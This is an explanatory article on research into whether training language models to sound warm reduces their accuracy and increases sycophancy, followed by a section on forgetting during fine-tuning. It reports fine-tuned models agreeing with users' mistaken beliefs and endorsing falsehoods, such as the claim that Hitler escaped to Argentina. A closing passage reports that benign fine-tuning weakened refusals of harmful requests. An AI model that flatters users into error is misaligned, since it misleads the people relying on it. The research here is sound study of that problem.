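Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, studied how users respond to an assistant's answers outside experiments, when no researcher has asked them to judge. They examined 489,283 pairs of an answer and the user's next message, drawn from two public collections, one of chats that users had shared and one of chats recorded with users' consent. In about three quarters of the pairs, the answer made a checkable claim or recommendation and the user responded to it.

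Users questioned the answer in 28.7% of those cases, either by asking for support ("Are you sure?") or by disputing it, and carried on in the rest. The rate varied widely between conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of those with at least five such exchanges, users questioned more than 70% of the answers.

The assistants often suggested that evidence existed without providing it. About 31.9% of the answers mentioned research, experts, reports or another outside authority, but only 1.33% contained a web address. The method for detecting these mentions was imprecise, and the collections may have lost links that users saw on screen. Even so, a model can also appear diligent just by adding a few words such as "research shows".

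Biswas and Lin acknowledge the limits of their records. A user who checked the answer on another website and found it correct would count as having accepted it. A user who questioned an answer may have been wrong to do so. An automated classifier assigned the labels. A human reviewer agreed with about nine in ten of the cases it labeled as scrutiny, but nobody measured how many it missed.

The study recorded eleven features of the answers, including expressions of confidence and uncertainty, but not warmth, so it can't show whether users check kind replies less. It also left out every answer that received no reply, so the shop's customer, who got an address and went to the post office, would not appear in the figures.

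### What a warm tone is good for

A warm tone can still help an assistant answer correctly, because the answer often depends on facts that only the user knows, some of them embarrassing. A customer who fears being scolded may not mention that she has already worn the coat she wants to return, and the assistant will then apply the wrong rule. Ovsyannikova and colleagues cite research in which people disclosed more personal information to a machine, perhaps because they did not fear being judged. That research concerns anonymity more than wording, but a scolding tone could easily undo the advantage.

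People also have to accept good advice before it can help them. A frightened patient may need reassurance before she can take in an instruction, and a person who feels dismissed may ignore correct advice. The ratings in these experiments don't show how often this happens, because nobody tracked what the participants did afterward.

Replies with a more caring tone are sometimes also better. Ovsyannikova and colleagues describe a study in which healthcare professionals compared ChatGPT's replies to medical questions on Reddit with physicians' replies, and rated ChatGPT's both more empathic and better. ChatGPT's replies were also much longer. The tone may have influenced how the professionals judged the content, or the longer replies may have covered more of what the patient had asked. Concern can also be part of a correct answer. If a man asks about a painkiller and mentions that he has been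 drinking to get through a divorce, an adviser who attends to his distress is more likely to notice the alcohol, which changes the medical advice.

A reader can reasonably treat a kind reply as some evidence that it is accurate. How strong that evidence is depends on how closely warmth and accuracy go together in the particular model, and training for warmth may change that.

### The same mistake in two tones

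Suppose a customer tells the web shop that her mother has been in hospital and that the coat she received forty days ago doesn't fit. She asks whether she can still return it. The shop's return period is thirty days, so both of these possible replies are wrong.

The neutral one reads:

> Yes, you can still return the coat. Our return period is 60 days from delivery, and yours arrived 40 days ago. You can send it to the address on the delivery note.

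The caring one reads:

> I'm so sorry to hear about your mother, and I hope she feels better soon. Yes, you can still return the coat, so that's one less thing to worry about. Our return period is 60 days from delivery, and yours arrived 40 days ago. You can send it to the address on the delivery note.

The customer can tell from either reply that the conclusion follows if the return period is sixty days, but not where the sixty-day figure came from. She mentioned the forty days in her message, so repeating them does not show that the assistant opened her order.

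The caring reply also takes account of her mother's illness. She can infer that the assistant used that part of her message, and perhaps that the shop wants its assistant to sound kind. But the assistant could sympathize using only what she had written, so its sympathy is no evidence that it consulted the returns policy. The neutral reply is no evidence of that either, though its brisk tone might be just as misleading if it suggests a clerk reading from the rules. A link to the returns policy would have let her find the mistake in both replies.

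## Whether training a model to sound warm makes it less accurate

The two replies about the coat differ only in tone, but a model trained to sound caring may also make more mistakes. Two research groups tested this by fine-tuning models on warmer versions of ordinary answers. One group, at the University of Oxford, found that error rates rose and attributed the rise to warmth. The other found similar losses in accuracy when it fine-tuned models on the same kind of conversations without changing the tone.

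### The Oxford experiment

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) base their definition of warmth on the stereotype content model. Their hypothesis came from research on human conversation, where people who want to seem kind often soften hard truths and avoid contradicting each other. If warm wording and these habits usually occur together in human writing, a model trained to write more warmly may also soften the truth and avoid contradiction more often.

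The researchers took 1,617 conversations from ShareGPT, a public collection of chats that users had with ChatGPT, and balanced them across factual, creative, technical and other requests. GPT-4o rewrote the chatbot's 3,667 answers to be warmer, with instructions to preserve meaning and facts. They compared 50 random rewrites with the originals. Even if all 50 were faithful, a sample of that size can't rule out mistakes in up to about 6% of the rest.

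The researchers then used the rewrites for SFT on five models: Llama-8b, Llama-70b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b and GPT-4o. After two passes through the data the models' wording was much warmer, and further passes added little, so the researchers tested the models at that point. They asked for free-text answers to questions with known right answers. Errors rose on all four question sets:

- MedQA, medical exam questions reworded as a user's question about a relative: 8.6 percentage points
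- TruthfulQA, questions that invite a common misconception: 8.4 points
- Disinfo, 125 questions about conspiracy theories and similar false claims: 5.4 points
- TriviaQA, general knowledge: 4.9 points

The error rate rose by 7.43 percentage points on average. The original models had been wrong on 4% to 35% of questions, depending on the question set, so the number of errors grew by about 60% on average.

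Ibrahim and colleagues also added a sentence or two to each question, expressing an emotion, describing the user's relationship with the model, or saying how much depended on the answer. The gap in error rate between warm and original models widened to 11.9 percentage points when the user expressed sadness and narrowed to 5.24 points when the user expressed admiration for the model. In a separate condition, where the user stated a wrong belief about the answer, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'.

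### How these averages relate to "+10 to +30"

The article's abstract gives the rise in error rates as 10 to 30 percentage points, but on plain questions the average rise was below 9 points in every question set. The article doesn't show how the range was calculated. The preprint of the same work, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), lists the gap for each model and each addition. The table shows a selection of these gaps, averaged over the four question sets. We calculated the last row.

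| Extra errors after warmth training, in points | Plain question | Sadness | Wrong belief | Sadness and wrong belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 2.3 | 6.8 | 6.9 |
| Llama-70b | 4.8 | 11.5 | 4.5 | 10.2 |
| Llama-8b | 0.2 | 13.0 | 5.2 | 15.1 |
| Qwen-32b | 9.7 | 20.8 | 13.2 | 27.5 |
| Mistral-Small | 15.1 | 9.2 | 13.4 | 13.9 |
| **Mean of the five models** | **6.8** | **11.3** | **8.6** | **14.7** |

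About a third of all the combinations in the preprint have a gap of 10 points or more, and most of those come from Qwen-32b and Mistral-Small. The abstract's range therefore fits the worse combinations. For a plain question, about 7 points is a better summary. (The regression behind the 7.43 figure gives somewhat more than the simple mean of 6.8, partly because Disinfo has fewer questions and counts for less.)

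The table also shows that the effect of sadness varied by model. In three models, the gap was much wider when the user was sad than when the question was plain, but in GPT-4o and Mistral-Small it was smaller. So a company can't assume that its own model will follow the average.

Sycophancy explains only part of the rise in errors. When users added a wrong belief to an otherwise plain question, accuracy fell by 4.9 points for the original models and 6.7 points for the warm models, so warmth training added less than two points to the drop. Most of the accuracy gap between the warm and original models was already there when the user stated no belief and the model had nobody to contradict. The 11-point figure in the article is higher than the 8.6 in the table because it also covers wrong beliefs combined with emotions and other additions.

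In the invented web shop example, the tuned model was 20 points less accurate than the base model on prompts with a mistaken belief or distress. Of these five models, only Qwen-32b lost that much accuracy under any condition in the table.

### Why standard tests missed the change

Ibrahim and colleagues tested the same models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Developers commonly use both to check general ability. Most scores barely changed. On MMLU, Qwen-32b went from 81.7% to 82.9% and Mistral-Small stayed at 70.5%. Llama-8b was the exception, falling from 63.8% to 55.2% on MMLU. GPT-4o also lost 2.1 points on MMLU, a small drop but more than the margins of error would explain. On AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, warm and original models refused at similar rates.

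The absence of sad users and mistaken beliefs from these tests can't be the full explanation, because the warm models also did worse on questions with neither. The format of the answer may matter more. On MMLU a model only has to pick a letter, while a free-text answer can vary in what it asserts, how firmly, and whether it mentions a popular falsehood. Asked whether Hitler died in Berlin or escaped to Argentina, the warm version of Mistral-Small replied that many people believe he escaped, and cited declassified documents in support.

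The researchers also set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words, to 0.8 for the four question sets and 0.2 for MMLU and GSM8K. Fine-tuning that makes a model slightly less sure of the right answer would cause more errors at the higher temperature. Nobody has tested how much of the difference this explains.

Mistral-Small had the largest rise in errors on plain questions and no loss on MMLU, while Llama-8b had almost no rise in errors on plain questions and the largest loss on MMLU. If the warm models had simply become less capable, the models with larger rises in errors should also have had larger losses on MMLU.

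### What the controls rule out

Warmth training changes several things at once, and Ibrahim and colleagues ran further comparisons to separate them.

Warm answers averaged 734 characters, compared with 877 for the others. A shorter answer has fewer chances to include the right fact, which matters because GPT-4o graded the answers and was instructed to accept any answer that was right in any part. But each additional 100 characters was associated with only 0.32 points fewer errors, so the 143-character difference accounts for about half a point. After adjusting for length, errors still rose by 6.99 points.

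Refusals may also have affected the comparison, because the researchers left them out of the error rates for every question set except Disinfo. Llama-70b refused about 4.5% of the MedQA questions before warmth training and 0.4% afterwards. If it had been refusing the harder questions, its original error rate would look too low. This could explain at most about four points of Llama-70b's gap on MedQA.

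A system prompt can make a model warmer without any training. The researchers used one to tell three of the original models to write like the user's closest and most supportive friend. This affected accuracy less, and less consistently, than fine-tuning did. According to the preprint, Qwen-32b became 4.1 points less accurate on plain questions (about two fifths of its loss after fine-tuning) and 9.3 points less accurate when the user stated a wrong belief (about seven tenths). Llama-70b became 4.4 points more accurate on plain questions. The prompt did not change Qwen-32b's weights, so damage from training can't explain the accuracy it lost with the prompt.

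In the most important control, the researchers trained "cold" versions of Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o on the same conversations, with answers that GPT-4o had made direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals to 13 points below them. They were consistently lower than the warm models' error rates, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of conditions. This suggests that fine-tuning on these conversations does not by itself explain the warm models' higher error rates.

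This reasoning has a weakness, which a little notation makes visible. Let d be the change in accuracy from fine-tuning on the conversations with their tone left alone, w the further change from making the answers warm, and c the further change from making them cold. If these effects simply add up, then:

- warm model: d + w
- cold model: d + c
- model trained on the same data with no change of tone: d

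The cold control shows the difference between the effects of warmth (w) and coldness (c), but not the size of either. On plain questions, Llama-70b lost 4.8 points after warm training and gained 7.1 after cold training, a difference of about 12 points. Warmth may have lowered accuracy by 12 points while coldness had no effect, in which case training on the conversations itself raised accuracy by 7 points. Or warmth may have had no effect, while training on the conversations lowered accuracy by 5 points and a direct, concise style raised it by 12. Measuring the effect of the training itself (d) would distinguish these cases, and that requires a same-data control, a model fine-tuned on the same conversations without the change of style.

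### The challenge from a same-data control

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) ran this control in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They rebuilt the ShareGPT dataset on a larger scale, with 15,870 conversations, and made three versions of it. The first kept ChatGPT's original answers. The second used answers rewritten with the Oxford group's warmth instructions. The third was "adaptive", with a tone that was direct for factual questions, firm for correcting users, professional for medical and safety matters, and warm for emotional support.

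They fine-tuned three models of about eight billion parameters on each version: Llama-3.1-8B (the Oxford group's Llama-8b), Qwen3-8B, and a small model from the DeepSeek-R1 family. The table gives changes from the base model on some of their 11 tests. They used MASK, the source of the Oxford group's Disinfo questions, to test honesty by checking whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, for example when a user requests an article that calls the moon landing a hoax.

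| Change in score, in points | Llama, no change of tone | Llama, warm | Qwen3, no change of tone | Qwen3, warm | DeepSeek, no change of tone | DeepSeek, warm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | −14 | +2 | +1 | −3 | −27 | −23 |
| TruthfulQA | −9 | −9 | −9 | −6 | −3 | −2 |
| MASK | −16 | −8 | +32 | +34 | −26 | −11 |
| TriviaQA | −2 | −6 | −5 | −9 | −14 | −5 |
| MedQA | −2 | −3 | −3 | −4 | −10 | −9 |

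The models trained with no change of tone often lost as much accuracy as the warm ones, or more. In 30 comparisons between the two versions, excluding the empathy test, the warm model scored higher in 16, the model with no change of tone scored higher in 11, and three were ties. On TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and MedQA, which both research groups used, the average difference between the two versions across the three models was less than half a point.

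Shi and colleagues attribute the losses to distribution shift. ShareGPT consists of long conversations, whereas most of the tests consist of standalone factual or reasoning questions, and training on long conversations can make a model worse at answering such questions. They state this strongly in the abstract: "Warmth is not the root cause, the distribution shift is." They are more careful when discussing the results, writing that the losses reflect both the mismatch and the choice of tone.

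Some of the largest losses are hard to interpret. Llama-8b solved 77% of GSM8K problems in the Oxford group's test, where it was told to reason step by step, but only 39% here, before any fine-tuning. Shi and colleagues found that the Oxford warmth prompt alone raised this score to 65%, perhaps because its detailed instructions led the model to organise its reasoning. The score may therefore reflect how the model lays out its work as much as its mathematical ability. MASK has only 125 questions, so chance can easily produce an 8-point difference between two models.

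The results for Llama-8b, the only model both groups fine-tuned, are less favourable to the challenge than the overall count. The version with no change of tone beat the warm version on six of the ten tests, including TriviaQA and MedQA, and tied on TruthfulQA.

The second group's experiments with system prompts also support the view that warmth reduces accuracy. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on GSM8K fell with each warmer prompt, from 91.5% to 84.6%. The Oxford prompt lowered its accuracy on TriviaQA from 73.2% to 62.0%, though scoring required an exact match and may have penalised correct answers that were worded differently. With Llama-8b, the same prompt cut the score on a test of medical reasoning from 43% to 22%. No training took place, so distribution shift from fine-tuning can't explain these losses. Shi and colleagues describe them as a mismatch between tone and task, which still makes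 tone part of the cause.

### Matching the data and the tone to the task

If distribution shift causes the damage, training data closer to the tests should do less harm. Shi and colleagues built a second dataset of 4,803 examples, many from the training portions of the tests. GPT-4o wrote each answer twice, once in a uniformly warm tone and once in a tone chosen for the kind of task.

Most of the losses disappeared after uniformly warm training. Llama-8b lost one point on GSM8K and nothing on TruthfulQA, and the DeepSeek model lost nothing on either. Distribution shift predicts this result, but the new dataset also differed in other ways. It was less than a third of the size, so training changed the models less. GPT-4o wrote all its answers, whereas the earlier version with no change of tone used older answers from ChatGPT. The experiment also had no version with a neutral tone, so it can't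 show how much warmth reduced accuracy within the better-matched data.

It can show how uniform warmth compares with an adaptive tone. On MASK, uniform warmth did worse in all three models:

| Change on MASK, in points | Uniformly warm | Adaptive tone |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | −23 | −8 |
| Qwen3 | −9 | +20 |
| DeepSeek | −13 | −6 |

Models trained to be warm to everyone went along more readily with requests to argue for something false than models trained to adapt their tone. The adaptive models had no such advantage on factual questions, scoring 2 to 4 points lower than the warm ones on MedQA. The adaptive Llama also lost 11 points on a programming test where the warm Llama gained 7.

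Neither adaptive nor uniform warmth training reduced sycophancy much. Shi and colleagues tested this with opinion questions in which users first described their own views. Llama-8b sided with the user 96% of the time before training and 90% after adaptive training, while uniform warmth training left the rate unchanged. The adaptive data included examples written to teach the model to correct users firmly, so this small improvement may come from the content of those answers as well as their tone.

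The group also built EMOFACT, a test of whether emotional wording affects accuracy. They added a sad, angry, happy or desperate sentence before or after each of 1,664 questions, which gave 13,312 new versions. On TriviaQA, these sentences lowered the base Llama's score by 4 points and the warm Llama's by 5. They lowered the base DeepSeek's score by 4 points and the warm DeepSeek's by 1. Warm training did not make the models noticeably more sensitive to emotion, in contrast to the Oxford result for Llama-8b.

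The contrast is weaker evidence than it looks. Shi and colleagues ran EMOFACT only on the base models and the models trained with the better-matched data. They did not run it on the models trained on warm ShareGPT answers, which most resemble the Oxford models. Also, the user states no mistaken belief in most of the test. One result even favours fine-tuning. On medical reasoning, emotional wording lowered the base Llama's score from 43% to 29%, but lowered the warm version's by only 4 points. The base model's score fell partly because it sometimes referred the user to crisis support instead of answering the question.

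### Why the two controls disagree

Fine-tuning on cold answers did little harm in the Oxford experiment, but fine-tuning on unchanged answers did considerable harm in the other experiment. The experiments differ in several ways that could explain this.

| | Ibrahim and colleagues | Shi and colleagues (ShareGPT data) |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 1,617 conversations, two passes | 15,870 conversations, one pass |
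| Adjustments to the weights | About 200 | About 500 |
| Learning rate (size of each adjustment) | 0.00001 | 0.00002 |
| Answers in the control | Cold rewrites by GPT-4o | Original ChatGPT answers |
| Models with a control | Qwen-32b, Llama-70b, GPT-4o | Three models of about 8 billion parameters |
| Format of the factual tests | Free text | Multiple choice or exact match |

The training settings are those for models with public weights, and the numbers of adjustments assume that each conversation is one training example.

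The second experiment used more than twice as many adjustments, twice the learning rate, and smaller models. These differences make damage from training itself more likely. The Oxford results support this, since Llama-8b was the only model with a large loss on MMLU, and Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that smaller models may be more susceptible. They did not train a cold version of Llama-8b, or of Mistral-Small, which had the largest rise in errors on plain questions. They trained the cold version of GPT-4o at a lower learning rate than the warm one, which makes that comparison less informative.

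The second group's control is harder to interpret because its warm answers came from GPT-4o and its unchanged ones from an older ChatGPT. If GPT-4o tidied or corrected the answers as it rewrote them, the improvement could have hidden a loss of accuracy from warmth. The adaptive version provides a partial check, because GPT-4o rewrote those answers too and made the factual ones direct. The warm and adaptive models were again almost equal on average across TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and MedQA, so these small models did not show the advantage of a direct style that the Oxford group found in larger ones.

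The test format may explain why. Shi and colleagues used multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA and MedQA, and the Oxford models had also shown little change on multiple-choice questions. A warm model that gives a vague or accommodating answer in free text may still pick the right letter, so finding no difference between training on warm and unchanged answers in these tests is compatible with the Oxford result. TriviaQA is the closest to a shared free-text test. On it, training on warm answers lowered accuracy by 4 points more than training on unchanged answers in two models, and by 9 points less in the third.

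The two groups also disagree about how to measure warmth. Ibrahim and colleagues used an automatic score to choose which version of each model to test. The score compares how likely a text is to follow words such as "My friend said" and "The stranger said". Shi and colleagues found that in only 31% of pairs did this score pick the answer that people considered more empathetic. But Ibrahim and colleagues also had people rate the models' answers, and the raters found the fine-tuned models warmer, so the claim that training worked does not depend on the score.

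The challenge to the Oxford argument is partly right. Fine-tuning on ShareGPT can reduce accuracy without changing tone, so the full 7.43-point rise in errors can't be attributed to warmth without a same-data control. But this doesn't show that warmth is harmless. The best evidence that warmth itself reduces accuracy comes from Qwen-32b, which lost accuracy after warm training, almost none after cold training, and some from a warm prompt without training. The evidence is weakest for Llama-70b, where a direct style may have helped and a warm prompt improved accuracy on plain questions.

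Ibrahim and colleagues also connect their result to OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update, but that update involved new reward signals, so it can't show whether imitating warm examples reduces accuracy.

### The experiment that would decide

A decisive test would train each model on four versions of the same conversations: the original answers, and GPT-4o rewrites in a neutral, a warm and a cold tone. Neither study included the neutral rewrites. Comparing them with the original answers would show what rewriting does, and comparing them with the warm and cold rewrites would show what each tone does.

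The test should include Llama-8b, Qwen-32b and Llama-70b so that its results can be compared with the earlier ones. It should also include at least one current model, because both groups fine-tuned models released in 2024 and 2025, and Shi and colleagues warn that their findings may not carry over to larger models. Each version needs several training runs, because a single run can score high or low by chance. The researchers would also have to check far more than 50 rewrites for changed facts, since a model that learns from softened or mistaken answers would become less accurate even if its tone had no effect.

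Every model should then answer the same questions as free text and as multiple choice, with and without a sad user and a mistaken belief. If distribution shift is responsible, the neutral and warm versions will lose about the same amount of accuracy in both formats. If warmth is responsible, the neutral version will stay about as accurate as the original model and the warm version will be less accurate, mainly in free text. Repeating the training with 1,617 and with 15,870 conversations would show whether the cause depends on the amount of data. Warmth might cause most of the harm after light training, and distribution shift might cause most of it after heavy training.

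## What fine-tuning does to tasks outside its training data

In the tone-neutral control by Shi and colleagues, models lost accuracy after training on ordinary conversations. Researchers call it forgetting when a model gets worse at something it could already do while learning from new examples. Forgetting can widen the input gap without showing up in a demonstration, because a team that writes both the training examples and the test prompts tends to cover the same subjects in both.

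### Why training on one task changes another

A language model has no separate compartment for returns policies. The same weights produce its answers on every subject, so an adjustment that improves one answer can change others. SFT adjusts the weights to minimise

L = −Σ log π(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁)

where x is a prompt, yₜ is the next word of the example answer, and π is the probability the model gives to that word. The sum covers the supplied examples and nothing else. If the web shop's examples are all about deliveries, a version of the assistant that can still work out percentages and a version that can't may have the same loss.

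*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) analyses a simplified model that mixes an old behaviour, in proportion β, with a new one. It proves that when the training data contain only the new behaviour, any β above zero adds to the loss, so the best solution drops the old behaviour entirely. A real model can forget less than this, because the prompt usually indicates which behaviour to use.

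Whether training on a new example worsens an old answer depends on the gradients of both examples. An example's gradient is the direction in which changing the weights would raise its loss fastest. A small training step of size η on the new example changes the loss on the old one by about −η × (g_new · g_old), so the step improves both answers if the gradients point in similar directions but worsens the old one if they point in opposite directions. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) tested this by training models on questions they had got wrong and then retesting them on questions they had got right. The models learned the new answers and forgot some of the old ones, mostly where the gradients conflicted strongly.

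### Feature distortion, step by step

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) gave an early and clear account of the trade-off, using image classifiers. The lower layers of such a model turn an image into features, and a final layer, the head, turns the features into an answer. Full fine-tuning trains all the layers, while linear probing trains only a new head.

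An invented example shows how full fine-tuning can go wrong. Suppose the right output is 3x₁ + 4x₂ and the original training has already produced the feature 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂, so the head only has to multiply it by 5. In every fine-tuning example, however, x₂ happens to be zero.

- Linear probing leaves the feature alone and finds the multiplier 5, since 5 × 0.6 = 3. The multiplier is also right for x₂, which never appeared in training, since 5 × 0.8 = 4.
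- Full fine-tuning, starting from a multiplier of zero, changes the multiplier and the feature together. The weight on x₁ grows from 0.6 to 1.78, and the multiplier stops at 1.68 because 1.68 × 1.78 is already about 3. The weight on x₂ stays at 0.8, since the examples give no reason to change it.
- The fine-tuned model therefore multiplies x₂ by 1.68 × 0.8, or 1.34, when the right figure is 4.

Both methods fit the training data perfectly, so no test on similar data would distinguish them. Kumar and colleagues call the uneven change in the feature "distortion".

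They then compared the methods on real images, including satellite pictures with a training set from North America and a test set from Africa and Europe. On images like those in training, full fine-tuning averaged 85.1% accuracy and linear probing 82.9%. Across ten sets of less familiar images, full fine-tuning averaged 59.3% and linear probing 66.2%. At these averages, full fine-tuning would be less accurate overall once more than about a quarter of the inputs were unfamiliar. Full fine-tuning still did better on the two test sets that closely copied the training set.

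The measured distortion was milder than in the invented example. In one dataset, features moved by an average of 0.0188 for familiar images and 0.0167 for unfamiliar ones, a small difference in the predicted direction. The proof also relies on a head that starts from random or zero values. Fine-tuning a chat model normally starts from an output layer that already works, which removes the main cause of the distortion. Because Kumar and colleagues compared two ways of adapting a model, their figures don't show how much accuracy a model loses relative to its untuned state. The part that carries over to language models is that training can change shared weights while the examples provide no check on the effects outside the training data.

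### Why style spreads further than competence

A style applies to almost every answer, unlike a fact, which applies to few. If a shop fine-tunes its assistant on 1,000 answers that all open with thanks, each one pushes the weights towards thanking customers, whatever the subject. Perhaps five of the answers mention customs duty for Norway, and those five contain no information about Switzerland.

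Arnav Gudibande's team showed this consequence in 2023, when many developers were training small open models on ChatGPT's answers. Raters found the fine-tuned models' answers competitive with ChatGPT's. But on tasks that the training data barely covered, fine-tuning closed little or none of the gap between the original models and ChatGPT. Those models are now obsolete, but the experiment still clearly shows that raters' approval can rise without a matching rise in competence.

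Style can also cause errors directly. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (Liang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) studies a simple model that chooses between two meanings, each of which it can express in several ways ("4", "four" and "The answer is 4" mean the same). Each expression gets a score for its meaning plus a score for its style, and the model outputs the expression with the highest total. Suppose "no" is the right answer to an old prompt and scores 0.4 points higher than "yes" on meaning. Fine-tuning on other prompts has raised the style score of "Yes, of course!" to 0.6, while the best way of saying no gets 0.1. The total for "yes" is now 0.1 points higher, so the model gives the wrong answer.

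Liang and colleagues prove that a teacher's style alone can cause a model to forget an old task, even if the model had mastered that task perfectly and the teacher's examples are all correct. The proof requires the teacher's preference for a phrase to be stronger for one meaning than for the other, and it uses a model far simpler than a language model. It doesn't show how often style causes forgetting in practice.

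### New facts and invented ones

Companies often fine-tune a model to teach it facts, such as details of their products and prices. In 2024, Zorik Gekhman's team fine-tuned a model on a mix of facts it could already produce and facts that were new to it. The model learned the new facts more slowly, and as it learned them it became more likely to invent answers to other questions. A plausible explanation is that training on new facts rewards the model for stating things its earlier training doesn't support, and it then does the same when answering other questions.

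Facts that a model has learned only in fine-tuning may also be the easiest to lose. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained a model further on chemistry texts after SFT and measured the change in its loss on 50,000 of the earlier SFT examples. The loss rose more on examples that had been less familiar to the model before SFT. If the same holds for the web shop's model, a later round of fine-tuning for tone would put its knowledge of the thirty-day return period at greater risk than its general knowledge. The shop can put the rule in the prompt so that it doesn't have to rely on the weights.

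### SFT and reinforcement learning

SFT usually trains a model on answers it didn't write, while reinforcement learning (RL) rewards answers the model writes itself. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on tasks with checkable answers. For SFT, the model trained on correct answers written by a larger model. For RL, a program scored each answer 1 if it was correct and 0 if it was wrong. The table shows the change in accuracy on the training task and the average change on other tasks, including mathematics and safety tests.

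| Change in accuracy, in points | SFT, trained task | SFT, other tasks | RL, trained task | RL, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction following | +25.2 | −27.8 | +18.4 | −3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | +11.1 | −38.5 | +14.6 | +0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic | +25.5 | −36.4 | +60.4 | +0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, instruction following | +24.2 | −5.6 | +17.0 | −0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, general knowledge | +9.4 | −14.6 | +8.4 | −0.2 |
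| Qwen 2.5 7B, arithmetic | +10.4 | −29.2 | +29.2 | +0.3 |

Every SFT run would have looked successful to a team that tested only the trained task. RL also benefited here from a reward for correct answers, whereas preference training rewards answers that raters approve of.

### Whether distance from the original model predicts forgetting

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, proposed that forgetting depends on how far fine-tuning moves a model's answers from those of the original. They measured the distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

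KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ π₀(y | x) × log(π₀(y | x) / π(y | x))

Here π₀ is the original model, π is the fine-tuned one, and the sum covers all possible answers y to a prompt x. The divergence is zero if the two models give every answer the same probability. If the original model says "yes" to a question half the time, the divergence is 0.02 when the fine-tuned model says "yes" 60% of the time and 0.51 when it does so 90% of the time.

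Shenfeld and colleagues averaged this divergence over prompts from the new task, so they could measure it without listing everything the model could do before. They first tested whether it predicted forgetting in a small network that had learned to classify pictures of clothing and handwritten digits. They then trained the network further only to tell even digits from odd ones, counting any even digit as a right answer for an even image. The divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing (R² = 0.96), while measures of how much the weights had changed accounted for 34–58%. In language models, the divergence accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting.

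The theory also explains why RL causes less forgetting than SFT. Suppose any even label counts as correct for an image of an 8, and the network answers "6" half the time, "2" a tenth of the time, and an odd digit otherwise. RL rewards both even answers, so it can leave "6" five times as likely as "2". SFT on demonstrations that always say "2" trains the network to stop answering "6", even though "6" is also correct. When Shenfeld and colleagues used SFT with the correct labels closest to the network's original behaviour, the network forgot even less than it did with RL. This is their best evidence that the distance from the original behaviour matters more than the training method.

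Later studies found a less consistent link between divergence and forgetting. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52. Training one small Llama model on a larger model's answers produced more divergence than training it on its own correct answers (48.4 against 39.3) but less forgetting (28.9 points against 34.6). The 0.52 may understate the relationship because it pools tasks, and divergences on the arithmetic task were often more than ten times those on the others. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderate positive correlation on one dataset and often a negative one on another, with only six data points for each combination of model and task. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) found no association between divergence and accuracy on old tasks under RL. *The Ephemeral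 Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (2026) found that in models of 1.2 billion parameters, larger divergence generally accompanied a greater rise in loss on earlier data. The link with benchmark scores was less consistent, and two Qwen3 models showed no consistent link even with loss.

A large divergence is therefore a reason to test old skills more thoroughly, but a small one doesn't show that they survived. A failed test doesn't prove that a skill is gone, either. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) found that fine-tuning quickly suppressed old behaviour in small models trained on an artificial grammar, while the internal representations behind that behaviour lasted much longer. This could make a lost skill easier to restore, but customers may still get wrong answers until it is.

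### How much of the forgetting comes from the training settings

In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) argue that the comparisons with RL made SFT look worse than it is. They repeated several of the experiments with a lower learning rate and smaller batches, which allow more weight updates in the same two passes through the data.

When Joshi and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 7B to use software tools, the model scored 1.03 points lower on the new task with gentler settings than with more aggressive ones, but 9.27 points higher on a collection of older tasks. The tool test has only 97 questions, so the 1.03-point difference amounts to one question. The more aggressive settings would be the better choice only if a team expected at least 90% of its prompts to involve tool use. They also revisited the 38.5-point loss in the table above, the largest that Chen and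 colleagues reported for SFT. With different settings, SFT matched RL on general knowledge and lost essentially nothing elsewhere.

Chen and colleagues had also tried a lower learning rate, which reduced forgetting but didn't reach the same accuracy on the new task, even with more passes. They tested it on SFT with the model's own answers, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. But the new evidence undermines the claim that SFT must cause forgetting because its examples come from outside the model. It also makes the higher learning rate a more likely cause of the losses in Shi and colleagues' control.

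Joshi and colleagues recommend adding the gain on the new task to the change on old tasks and choosing the settings with the highest total. By this rule, the SFT run with the 38.5-point loss scores 11.1 − 38.5, or −27.4, and the corresponding RL run scores 14.8. The equal weights are a convention, and a company could instead weight each task by its share of production prompts. A stricter alternative is to limit the loss on old tasks and choose the settings with the largest gain on the new task within that limit.

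### Harmless data can weaken refusals

Fine-tuning can also change how often a model refuses harmful requests, which a demonstration about deliveries would not show. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained two models on 6,000 medical questions with correct answers and then gave them 35 harmful requests from a standard test. Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate fell by 19 percentage points. Qwen3.5-9B can reason step by step before answering, and its refusal rate fell by 31 points with reasoning switched off. With reasoning on, the rate fell by 9 points, which was within the noise.

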